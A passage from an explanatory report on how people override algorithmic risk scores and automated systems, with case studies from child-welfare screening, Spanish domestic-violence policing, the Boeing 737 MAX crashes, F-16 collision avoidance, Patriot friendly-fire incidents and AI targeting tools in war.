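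A smaller gap is also not necessarily better for children, because a group with more children in danger could justify more investigations. Cheng and colleagues therefore measured accuracy too, counting a decision to investigate as correct if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. On the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff using it for 46.5%. On the corrected data, staff were right for 50.4% and the tool alone for 48.4%, so Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was more accurate.

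The measure also has a version of the selective labels problem seen in bail research, because a county is very unlikely to remove a child from a family that no one has visited.

### What screeners know that the tool does not

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in 2021 to find out why staff disagreed with the tool. They found that staff relied mostly on the details of the allegation and on who was making it. The tool tended to give high scores to families with many earlier reports, but a screener on the phone might realise that the reports came from separated parents who kept reporting each other. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode it. In another, the score was low, but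 the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting, and staff chose to investigate.

Since 2018, the tool has factored in the type of allegation, but only through broad categories such as neglect or substance abuse. It also predicts risk up to two years ahead, while staff are often asking whether a child is safe now.

Most of the staff knew little about how the tool worked. The county published its documentation online but deliberately told staff little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff experimented instead, guessing scores before running the tool or calculating a score with and without a particular relative to see how much it changed. They learned something this way, but the tool still often surprised them. An operator who doesn't understand a tool can still sensibly override it if she has important information that it lacks, but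 it is much harder for her to tell whether the score already reflects what she knows.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of the Allegheny studies shows whether the tool made children safer. The best evidence comes from a trial of a similar tool in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly assigned the families of 4,681 children to two groups. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could see a score from 1 to 20 for families in one group but not the other.

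The score estimated the chance that the county would remove the child from home within two years. It relied mainly on the family's history and did not include the current allegation. Using it was voluntary, and no score made an investigation mandatory. Still, the teams wrote it down in at least 73% of cases where they could see it.

Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower. For scale, children whom the county removed during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations worse on this index than other children. The teams investigated more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer of the healthier children, without investigating more families overall.

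The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so they do not seem to have achieved this by following the score. Notes from their meetings suggest that they spent more time on family structure and recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation.

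Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, reports something similar from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers noticed very high or very low scores but ignored middling ones. They did not object to the tool on principle, but when they disagreed with a score, they explained that it relied too heavily on the past or lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. The Colorado trial shows that a score can still help people who don't follow it.

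The trial's results still call for some caution. The fall in the index was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had chosen its six outcomes in advance but not how to combine them. Hospital visits are an indirect measure of maltreatment. The county was richer than average and mostly white, and only 4% of the children in the sample were Black. Encouragingly, the teams investigated low-scoring Black children less often when they could see the score, but the numbers are small.

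Grimon and Mills also estimated that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not legally test this directly, so the estimate depends on their modelling and is less certain than the comparison between the two groups.

### VioGén and the Spanish police

Spain launched VioGén in 2007 to protect women from partners or former partners who had attacked or threatened them. When a woman reports violence, a police officer asks her a set of questions and enters the answers. The software estimates how likely another attack is. The original risk levels were no apparent risk (often translated as "negligible"), low, medium, high and extreme.

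The risk level determines what protection the woman gets. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers discreetly check on women with the lowest scores from time to time. At the highest level, they may give a woman an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her house. The score also goes to the prosecutors and judges who handle her case. Officers reassess her risk periodically, more often if it is high.

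Officers are supposed to correct the software if the evidence points the other way. But *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (The New York Times, 2024) reports that officials say officers accept about 95% of the software's scores. According to most published descriptions of the police protocol, officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. If so, the 95% includes some scores that officers thought were too high but could not lower.

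The deaths of women with low scores have raised the most serious doubts. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The New York Times found a judicial review of 98 of these killings, which showed that 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk. Of all women scored as negligible risk, about 8% have reported being harmed again, as have about 14% of those scored as low risk.

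These figures don't show how well the software ranks women by risk. If 80% of all women received one of the two lowest scores, and 56% of those killed were in that group, women with higher scores would still have been about three times as likely to be killed. The police also protect high-scoring women more, which should prevent some killings and make the scores look less accurate than they were. The totals also don't show how many of the 55 women had told an officer something that should have raised their score. But the figures do show that a low score doesn't guarantee safety, so an officer who assumes it does will sometimes be disastrously wrong.

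Some victims' groups reject the idea of a low score altogether, arguing that going to the police is itself dangerous because of how an abuser may react, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*. The report also says that police officers seldom have training in gender-based violence and that some rely blindly on the software, but that hardly anyone thinks women would be better off without VioGén.

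The Spanish interior ministry was slow to let outsiders examine VioGén. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, approached it several times from 2018 and offered a free, confidential audit. The ministry welcomed the idea, but Eticas (2024) says nothing came of it. In 2021, Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that 80% of the women it interviewed had problems with VioGén and that only 35% of women knew their score. Women who come to an audit through a support group may not be typical, so these percentages are probably a poor guide to how common the problems are.

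In January 2025, the government announced a major overhaul, The New York Times reported in *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The revised system, VioGén 2, dropped the lowest level, so the software can no longer rate a woman as facing no apparent risk. Officers therefore don't have to catch cases where that rating would be wrong. The 95% figure and the deaths above come from the older system, and no comparable public figure yet shows how often officers change the new scores.

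### Prisons in Catalonia and job centres in Poland

Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi, introduced in 2009, to score the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or become violent, and the scores can influence parole decisions. Press reports from around 2021 said that staff disagreed with the scores in only about 3% of cases.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Critics attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. After a ruling by Poland's Constitutional Tribunal in 2018, the government scrapped the system in 2019.

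### Testing whether a score changes a decision

Low override rates like these can't show whether the software changed anyone's decision. The bail trials tested this by hiding the score in randomly chosen cases. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, every case had a score, but which score the expert saw was random.

The experiment, published in 2026, took place at a selective American university during its 2022 admissions round. The researchers built two models in the same way to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, but trained one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, but gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

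This design avoids the unfairness of deliberately worsening some applicants' scores, because both scores were genuine predictions and the university could reasonably have used either. If the officers' decisions depended on the score, applicants who happened to get the higher of their two scores should have been admitted more often.

They were, but only by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Applicants with high scores got in much more often than those with low scores, but that alone doesn't show that officers were following the software. The officers and the models were probably both responding to the same strong applications.

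The result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the university admitted so few people. Only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed got in when officers saw the lower score. The margin of error for the effect of showing the higher score runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 1.1, so a higher score could have improved an applicant's chances by a quarter. When the two scores differed, the gap averaged only about two points. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if officers had no score, or if a low score triggered a rejection that they had to override.

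Spain could run a version of this test with two equally accurate versions of VioGén, but the test would be harder to justify because the score determines how closely the police protect a woman. Having officers record their own estimate before seeing the score, as Sánchez recommends for clinicians, would be safer.

### Why screeners override more than officers

The override rate in Allegheny is 21% in Cheng and colleagues' study and 34% in De-Arteaga and colleagues', which used different data and the scores that staff actually saw. Both rates cover only the families with the highest removal scores, whereas the Spanish rate covers women at every risk level. The gap between the Allegheny and Spanish rates is probably too large for this difference alone to explain.

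The most convincing explanation is how much staff know that the score leaves out. The first Allegheny tool didn't use anything said in the call, so the screener always had information to add. A Spanish officer may notice that the woman is terrified or that her answers are inconsistent, but much of what he knows comes from asking the questions that feed the software, so it is already in the score. This explanation also fits the Colorado trial, where the tool excluded the current allegation and workers assessed it themselves.

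Workload also discourages staff from treating cases as high risk. Allegheny can investigate only some of the families reported to it, so rejecting a high score frees an investigator for another child. In Spain, raising a score means officers have to provide more protection. Workload can't explain every override, though, because Allegheny's screeners also investigated about 30% of the families with the lowest displayed scores, which added to the county's work.

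The effort of overriding seems to deter people less than one might expect. Allegheny's supervisors had to explain in writing why they rejected a mandatory label, and they still rejected it often. But they were specialists whose job was to review these decisions. The same paperwork may deter a patrol officer or a job-centre clerk who handles many kinds of case much more.

Fear of blame probably discourages overrides in both places, as it may with bail judges. If a child dies after a supervisor has rejected a score of 19, the file records her decision and reasons, while an officer who left a score unchanged can blame the ministry's software. No study here measured how much this fear affected screeners or officers, but Allegheny's supervisors evidently overrode the tool anyway.

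Their experience may have helped. Three of the four supervisors Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had done the job before the tool existed, as had at least four of the nine screeners. If newer staff do follow the scores more closely, the county's override rate could fall as experienced staff leave, even if the tool doesn't improve.

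## The Boeing 737 MAX: an override that crews could not use in time

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The function behind the crashes was a simple automatic rule, not AI, but it matters for human override because the pilots had a way to switch it off and both crews still lost control. Unlike a child-protection supervisor, who can look through a family's records before rejecting a score they doubt, the pilots had a few minutes to work out what was wrong while flying an aircraft whose nose kept dropping.

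### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. These engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in some unusual conditions, such as close to a stall, according to a review by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020). Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the column feel heavier. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, Boeing also needed MCAS to make the aircraft handle enough like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

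Pilots raise and lower the nose with two parts of the tail. Pushing or pulling the control column moves the elevators, which are hinged flaps on the horizontal stabiliser. The stabiliser is a small wing that can also tilt. Pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting this tilt with electric switches until it flies steadily without anyone pushing or pulling the column.

MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. It activated only when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had one such sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. MCAS could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full movement took about nine seconds.

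A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches, but releasing the switches reset the system. If the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A faulty sensor could show a steep angle for the whole flight.

KNKT lists three ways a crew could have coped. They could leave the trim switches alone so that MCAS didn't reset, hold them long enough to fully undo each MCAS movement, or use two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that tilted the stabiliser. Using the trim switches was the natural response, but short corrections could leave a pilot worse off than making none, because each one allowed MCAS another full movement.

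### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and Lion Air's maintenance contractor had fitted it without noticing the error. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall. The displays then warned that the left and right instruments disagreed about airspeed and altitude.

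MCAS started once the crew had raised the flaps. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) that MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept the aircraft under control by trimming the nose back up each time, then handed over to the first officer. MCAS then ran for eight seconds and moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6.

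After more of these exchanges, the force on the column reached 103 pounds (about 47 kg) and the aircraft was still descending. US rules allow no more than 75 pounds for a short two-handed pull. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The checklist tells crews to use the cutout switches for a runaway stabiliser, but the pilots never recognised the problem as one. They were working on the airspeed warning instead. KNKT's timings suggest that the first officer found the checklist about four minutes after the captain first asked for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Meanwhile, air traffic control gave them eight heading changes, partly because they had not declared an emergency.

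### The crew who saved the same aircraft

A different crew had flown this aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta the night before, with the same faulty sensor and the same warnings. The captain compared the instruments, decided that his own were wrong and gave the controls to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat then warned that the aircraft was diving.

After MCAS had moved the stabiliser three times, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and used the cutout switches to disconnect its motor. He reconnected the motor a few minutes later, but the problem returned, so he disconnected the motor again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely, with the column still shaking.

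This crew had the advantage of a third pilot watching, and the captain knew that engineers had just replaced the left sensor, which gave him reason to distrust his instruments. The crew still took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem.

Little of what they learned reached the next crew. The captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings but not the shaking column or his use of the cutout switches. Someone returned the switches to normal after landing. Engineers worked on the reported warnings and released the aircraft. An alert that the two angle sensors disagreed would probably have led them to the fault. Boeing had intended this alert for every 737 MAX, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not chosen.

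After the crash, the FAA concluded from the earlier flight that an average crew that did not know about the fault could deal with it using existing procedures. The earlier flight was weak evidence for this, because its crew had an extra pilot and a warning about the sensor, and the only other crew to face the fault had crashed. Still, the FAA recognised that the aircraft was unsafe, and in November 2018 it ordered airlines to tell pilots about the nose-down movements and the cutout switches.

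### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, a 737 MAX left Addis Ababa and suffered a similar fault, with its left sensor reading 59 degrees higher than the right. The NTSB's account relies on the preliminary Ethiopian report. The captain only partly reversed the first MCAS movement. He fully reversed the second, but some nose-down trim remained from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, used them.

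This stopped MCAS but did not put the stabiliser back. With the motor disconnected, the pilots could only do that by turning a wheel on the console between them, which moved the stabiliser through cables and a screw. The wheel is harder to turn at higher speeds because the force of the air on the stabiliser rises roughly with the square of the aircraft's speed, so flying 40% faster about doubles it. Pulling on the column also makes the wheel harder to turn, because the raised elevators put more load on the screw. The pilots had to keep pulling to hold the nose up, and if they had let go to make the wheel easier to turn, the aircraft would have dived when it was already close to the ground.

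That may be why they seem to have reconnected the motor. About 32 seconds before the crash, the recorder shows two brief electric trim movements, which were possible only with the motor connected. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

Because of concerns that the force needed to turn the trim wheel had played a part in the accidents, the FAA required an analysis and tests, including measurements of pilots' strength on a mock-up. Boeing used the results to show that the system met the rules up to the maximum operating speed. It is uncertain how much the wheel contributed to the second crash, but that crew found the official override and still could not recover.

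### Three seconds to react, minutes to understand

Boeing's safety analysis assumed, following FAA guidance, that pilots would respond correctly to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. In that time, MCAS moved the stabiliser by only 0.81 degrees, which a pilot could counter by pulling on the column.

The captain of Lion Air flight 610 did pull back on the column that quickly, less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, but he didn't use the trim switches until it had run for ten seconds. A pilot can pull back when the nose drops without knowing the cause, but has to diagnose the problem before choosing the cutout switches. The successful crew's 3 minutes and 40 seconds is a much better guide to how long that can take.

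The manuals and training did not mention MCAS, according to a presentation published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2020). KNKT adds that pilots moving from the older 737 did not practise the runaway stabiliser procedure again. The pilots had the authority and a switch to override MCAS, but too little information and time.

Before certification, Boeing tested how pilots in a simulator responded to an unwanted stabiliser movement. The NTSB found that these tests left out the faulty sensor that would cause the movement, so the pilots did not also have to deal with the shaking control column and the speed and altitude warnings. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation but judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed pilots would trim the aircraft fully each time.

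According to KNKT, the tests also covered a movement of only 0.6 degrees, the limit at high speed, and not the 2.5 degrees possible at low speed. This is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's statement that Boeing reassessed the hazard in a simulator after extending MCAS to low speeds.

These assumptions affected the design of MCAS, which in effect relied on the pilots instead of a second sensor. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", and this rating did not require a detailed study of what a single fault could do. According to AINonline (2020), the US transport department's inspector general found that engineers let MCAS depend on one sensor because Boeing had not assessed the risk as catastrophic. Boeing also presented MCAS as a small change to an existing trim system, so the FAA did not examine it closely.

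Boeing's assumption had some basis, since one crew used the switches successfully and the Lion Air captain countered MCAS many times without them. KNKT also found that the first officer's training records showed earlier trouble with aircraft handling and checklists, and it criticised the airline's maintenance and reporting. A better crew might have survived, but airlines employ pilots of varying ability, and the NTSB argues that designers should limit the consequences of human error.

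### How the redesign gave pilots back control

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS is still on the aircraft, but it works differently:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Relied on one | Compares two and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Could start again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming | Acts once, then not until the measured angle has fallen |
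| Limit | Each movement added to the last | Stops while the column alone can still control the aircraft |
| Sensor disagreement message | Only with an optional display | On every aircraft |

Both accident aircraft would have failed the sensor comparison by a wide margin. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is right, but a disagreement is reason enough to keep MCAS off, because the system is there for unusual manoeuvres and the aircraft can fly normally without it.

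The limit on movement does the most to restore the pilots' authority. If MCAS activates wrongly, a pilot can now raise the nose by pulling back on the control column, the response the Lion Air captain made in less than two seconds. The cutout switches remain, but survival should no longer depend on the crew using them in time. The FAA also required Boeing to address a very unlikely computer failure that needed a quick response from the pilots. A new monitor compares the two flight control computers and stops false trim commands.

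The FAA concluded that no failure of the redesigned trim system requires exceptional skill or immediate action. It had approved the original design too, so its conclusion alone might not be very reassuring, but an independent board and several foreign regulators also reviewed the changes. Boeing added training on MCAS and revised the emergency procedures.

### A fighter system that overrules the pilot

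The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground, including one who is unconscious and can't respond to an alarm. In a study of test pilots' trust in the system, Lyons, Ho and colleagues explain that pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or because a hard turn has drained blood from the brain and made them faint.

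*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's documentation for an open-source version of such a system, describes software that continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. If a collision is imminent, the F-16 system rolls the wings level and pulls up, at five times the force of gravity according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. It waits until the last instant because a pilot flying low on purpose may still intend to pull up.

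The designers' first priority was to avoid making things worse, their second was to avoid interfering with normal flying, and their third was to prevent a crash. If the software can't verify sensor data on the aircraft's position in the air, it switches itself off. The order makes sense because needless pull-ups would annoy pilots and might lead them to turn the software off, much as doctors stop reading drug alerts after repeated false ones.

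Pilots can cancel the manoeuvre, though how much power to give them was controversial. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* reports that an early test version let pilots override it at any point because they insisted on final authority. But the aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of height during a 0.3-second override, so the test team stopped pilots from rolling or turning during a recovery and let them only pull up harder. Pilots could still cancel the recovery completely with a switch on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. The version in service also has an override, but its details may differ.

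Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower count, 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older. Neither source is independent, and nobody can prove that each pilot would otherwise have died. The claim is most convincing for pilots who were unconscious. Popular Science describes two who fainted over a Nevada training range and regained consciousness after the system had begun pulling them up.

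Pilots resisted the idea at first. NASA's Mark Skoog, who worked on the system, said their opinion reversed completely within weeks of its introduction, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association.

### Why the simpler machine was harder to control

Auto GCAS is much more complicated than MCAS, but it is easier to cancel and less likely to act on bad information. The complexity of a machine's rule is therefore a poor guide to whether an operator can override it. On the 737 MAX, the trouble came from the connections between simple parts, as Charles Perrow's theory of accidents in complex systems predicts. One faulty sensor affected the stall warning, the displays and MCAS, so the pilots saw several problems and had to guess that they shared a cause.

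The comparison is a little biased against MCAS, because people study it for its failures and Auto GCAS for its successes. The two systems also do different jobs. Auto GCAS intervenes when the pilot has failed. It needs only one manoeuvre because F-16s climb far better than airliners. The FAA VAIL Project says that slower aircraft need a choice of at least three manoeuvres, which makes the decision harder.

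Still, giving the operator more power to override isn't always safer. The Auto GCAS team limited that power because a confused pilot could ruin the recovery in a fraction of a second. Boeing let pilots stop MCAS completely, but they had to diagnose the problem first, which took even the successful crew nearly four minutes. A designer who relies on an operator to correct a fault needs to test ordinary operators with all the alarms the fault would set off. In 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to account for these combined alarms.

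## Air defence and target selection in war

Air defence crews can have even less time than the 737 MAX pilots had. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 about ten days apart, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptor missiles at hostile ones.

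Hawley, an Army psychologist, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

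Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where far more objects can be mistaken for a missile. When it entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles came in too fast for operators to handle every step, so crews switched it on. Hawley thinks Patriot's apparent success in that war made the Army complacent. He had warned about relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

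### The Tornado

An RAF Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into how this happened.

The software classified objects partly by their flight path and partly by whether they answered a radio query called IFF (identification friend or foe). Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

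The aircraft did not answer the query because its IFF equipment had a fault. This was most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know about it. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used.

The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could talk to headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The inquiry thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

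The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but not to identify false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The US investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

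It is not clear that the Patriot crew showed automation bias. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning had five other indicators to check. The Patriot crew had the symbol on the screen and an unanswered query, and both pointed to a missile. Telling the crew to be more sceptical would have helped only if it made them wait, or if someone had also given them something else to check.

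### The F/A-18

Commanders then tried to make sure someone took a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

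Accounts of the false track differ. According to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the official US inquiry concluded that the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that headquarters then wrongly designated the jet's path as a missile track.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor. Hawley thinks this was unfair, because the evidence against the track looked much clearer afterwards than it had at the time. The standby rule was supposed to give people an extra chance to say no, but it turned a routine order to prepare into permission to fire.

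### What the inquiries concluded about trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

The batteries engaged 11 targets and shot down two aircraft by mistake, so 18% of their engagements were errors. Measured against all 41,000 sorties, the error rate was about 1 in 20,000. The sepsis software had a similar problem with rare cases. An operator who refused every shot would have saved both aircraft but let nine missiles through.

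The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a war with over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. It also blamed the IFF system, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and the weak links between batteries and other radars.

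Hawley is less hopeful about giving operators more to supervise. He began investigating after a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He concluded that people are very bad at staying alert this way, and that a supervised system is in practice automatic when its crew is poorly trained. After 1991, the Army had shortened training and put less experienced people in the control stations.

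Officers had also become worse at keeping track of everything in the air because 12 years of training had focused on ballistic missiles, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). This is a form of deskilling, although the narrow training may have caused it more than the automation did.

The Army has since increased oversight of decisions to fire and taught trainees to question the software's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when crews faced situations they had not practised.

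### When people misidentify the aircraft

Operators can also do harm by overriding a system that is right. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air flight 655. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

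In December 2024, another US cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, about a week after the ship's strike group arrived there. Nobody died. Houthi forces had fired dozens of missiles at the Navy in recent months, and someone mistook the jet for one. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," and word of a possible mistake spread, but for some minutes nobody gave an order. Janes reports that the Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser.

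The Navy's explanation is mostly that people failed to challenge one another. The Patriot inquiries dealt more with software and displays. But in both wars, the person who could stop the shooting either did not receive or did not act on information that could have saved an aircraft, and giving operators more authority would not fix that.

### Software that proposes targets

Patriot's operators respond to something already in the air. Other military software is used earlier, to search intelligence and suggest whom or what to attack. Kahn and colleagues call these programs decision-support systems because a person can accept or reject their suggestions.

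The most disputed example is Lavender, an AI system the Israeli army has used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published an account based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army knew from checking a sample that about 10% of the markings were wrong.

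The army denied this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The check they described would have caught hardly any of these errors, because confirming that someone is a man does not show that he is a militant. In the accuracy formula, *d* (the share of wrong recommendations that operators override) would have been close to zero for men, however honestly the officers did the check.

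Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they say the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders chose to require. If so, the most important human decision was the commanders' choice of threshold, much as the cut-off mattered more than the ranking in Wisconsin's bail courts. This would place responsibility higher up the chain of command, but it would not make the threshold acceptable. They discuss the question only in a footnote, and the public evidence does not settle it.

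The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 an Army corps used it with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Citing Bloomberg, they write that US Central Command reportedly relied on Maven in the 2026 war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. This helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

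These figures measure speed and staffing. Kahn and colleagues give no figures for how often commanders rejected a target or how often Maven was wrong. A cell of 20 could be as accurate as one of 2,000, but it has fewer people who might notice that a building is a school. Ukraine also uses software, including a system called Delta, that combines battlefield data and makes recommendations.

Kahn and colleagues describe these tools as advisory. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike, so the person who switched it on may not know exactly what or when it will hit. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if its pilot chooses the target and decides to attack. Patriot is much closer to autonomous in automatic mode, although an operator can still stop it. Anews, a Turkish outlet, notes that public information often does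 not show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Armies often propose training as the remedy for automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how background knowledge of AI affects how much people rely on it, using a task similar to a Patriot crew's. The study surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

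Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

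Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining quiz answers, experience with programming and AI applications, and how much the person had heard or read about AI. They then estimated how often people with different scores would change their answer after advice from an AI:

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall background in AI | 20% | 25% | 16% |
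| Familiarity from news, friends and so on | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience of using AI or programming | 20% | 25% | 18% |

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. A short introduction to AI might make operators defer to it more, at least at first. But the experiment compared people who already had different levels of AI background and did not train anyone, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

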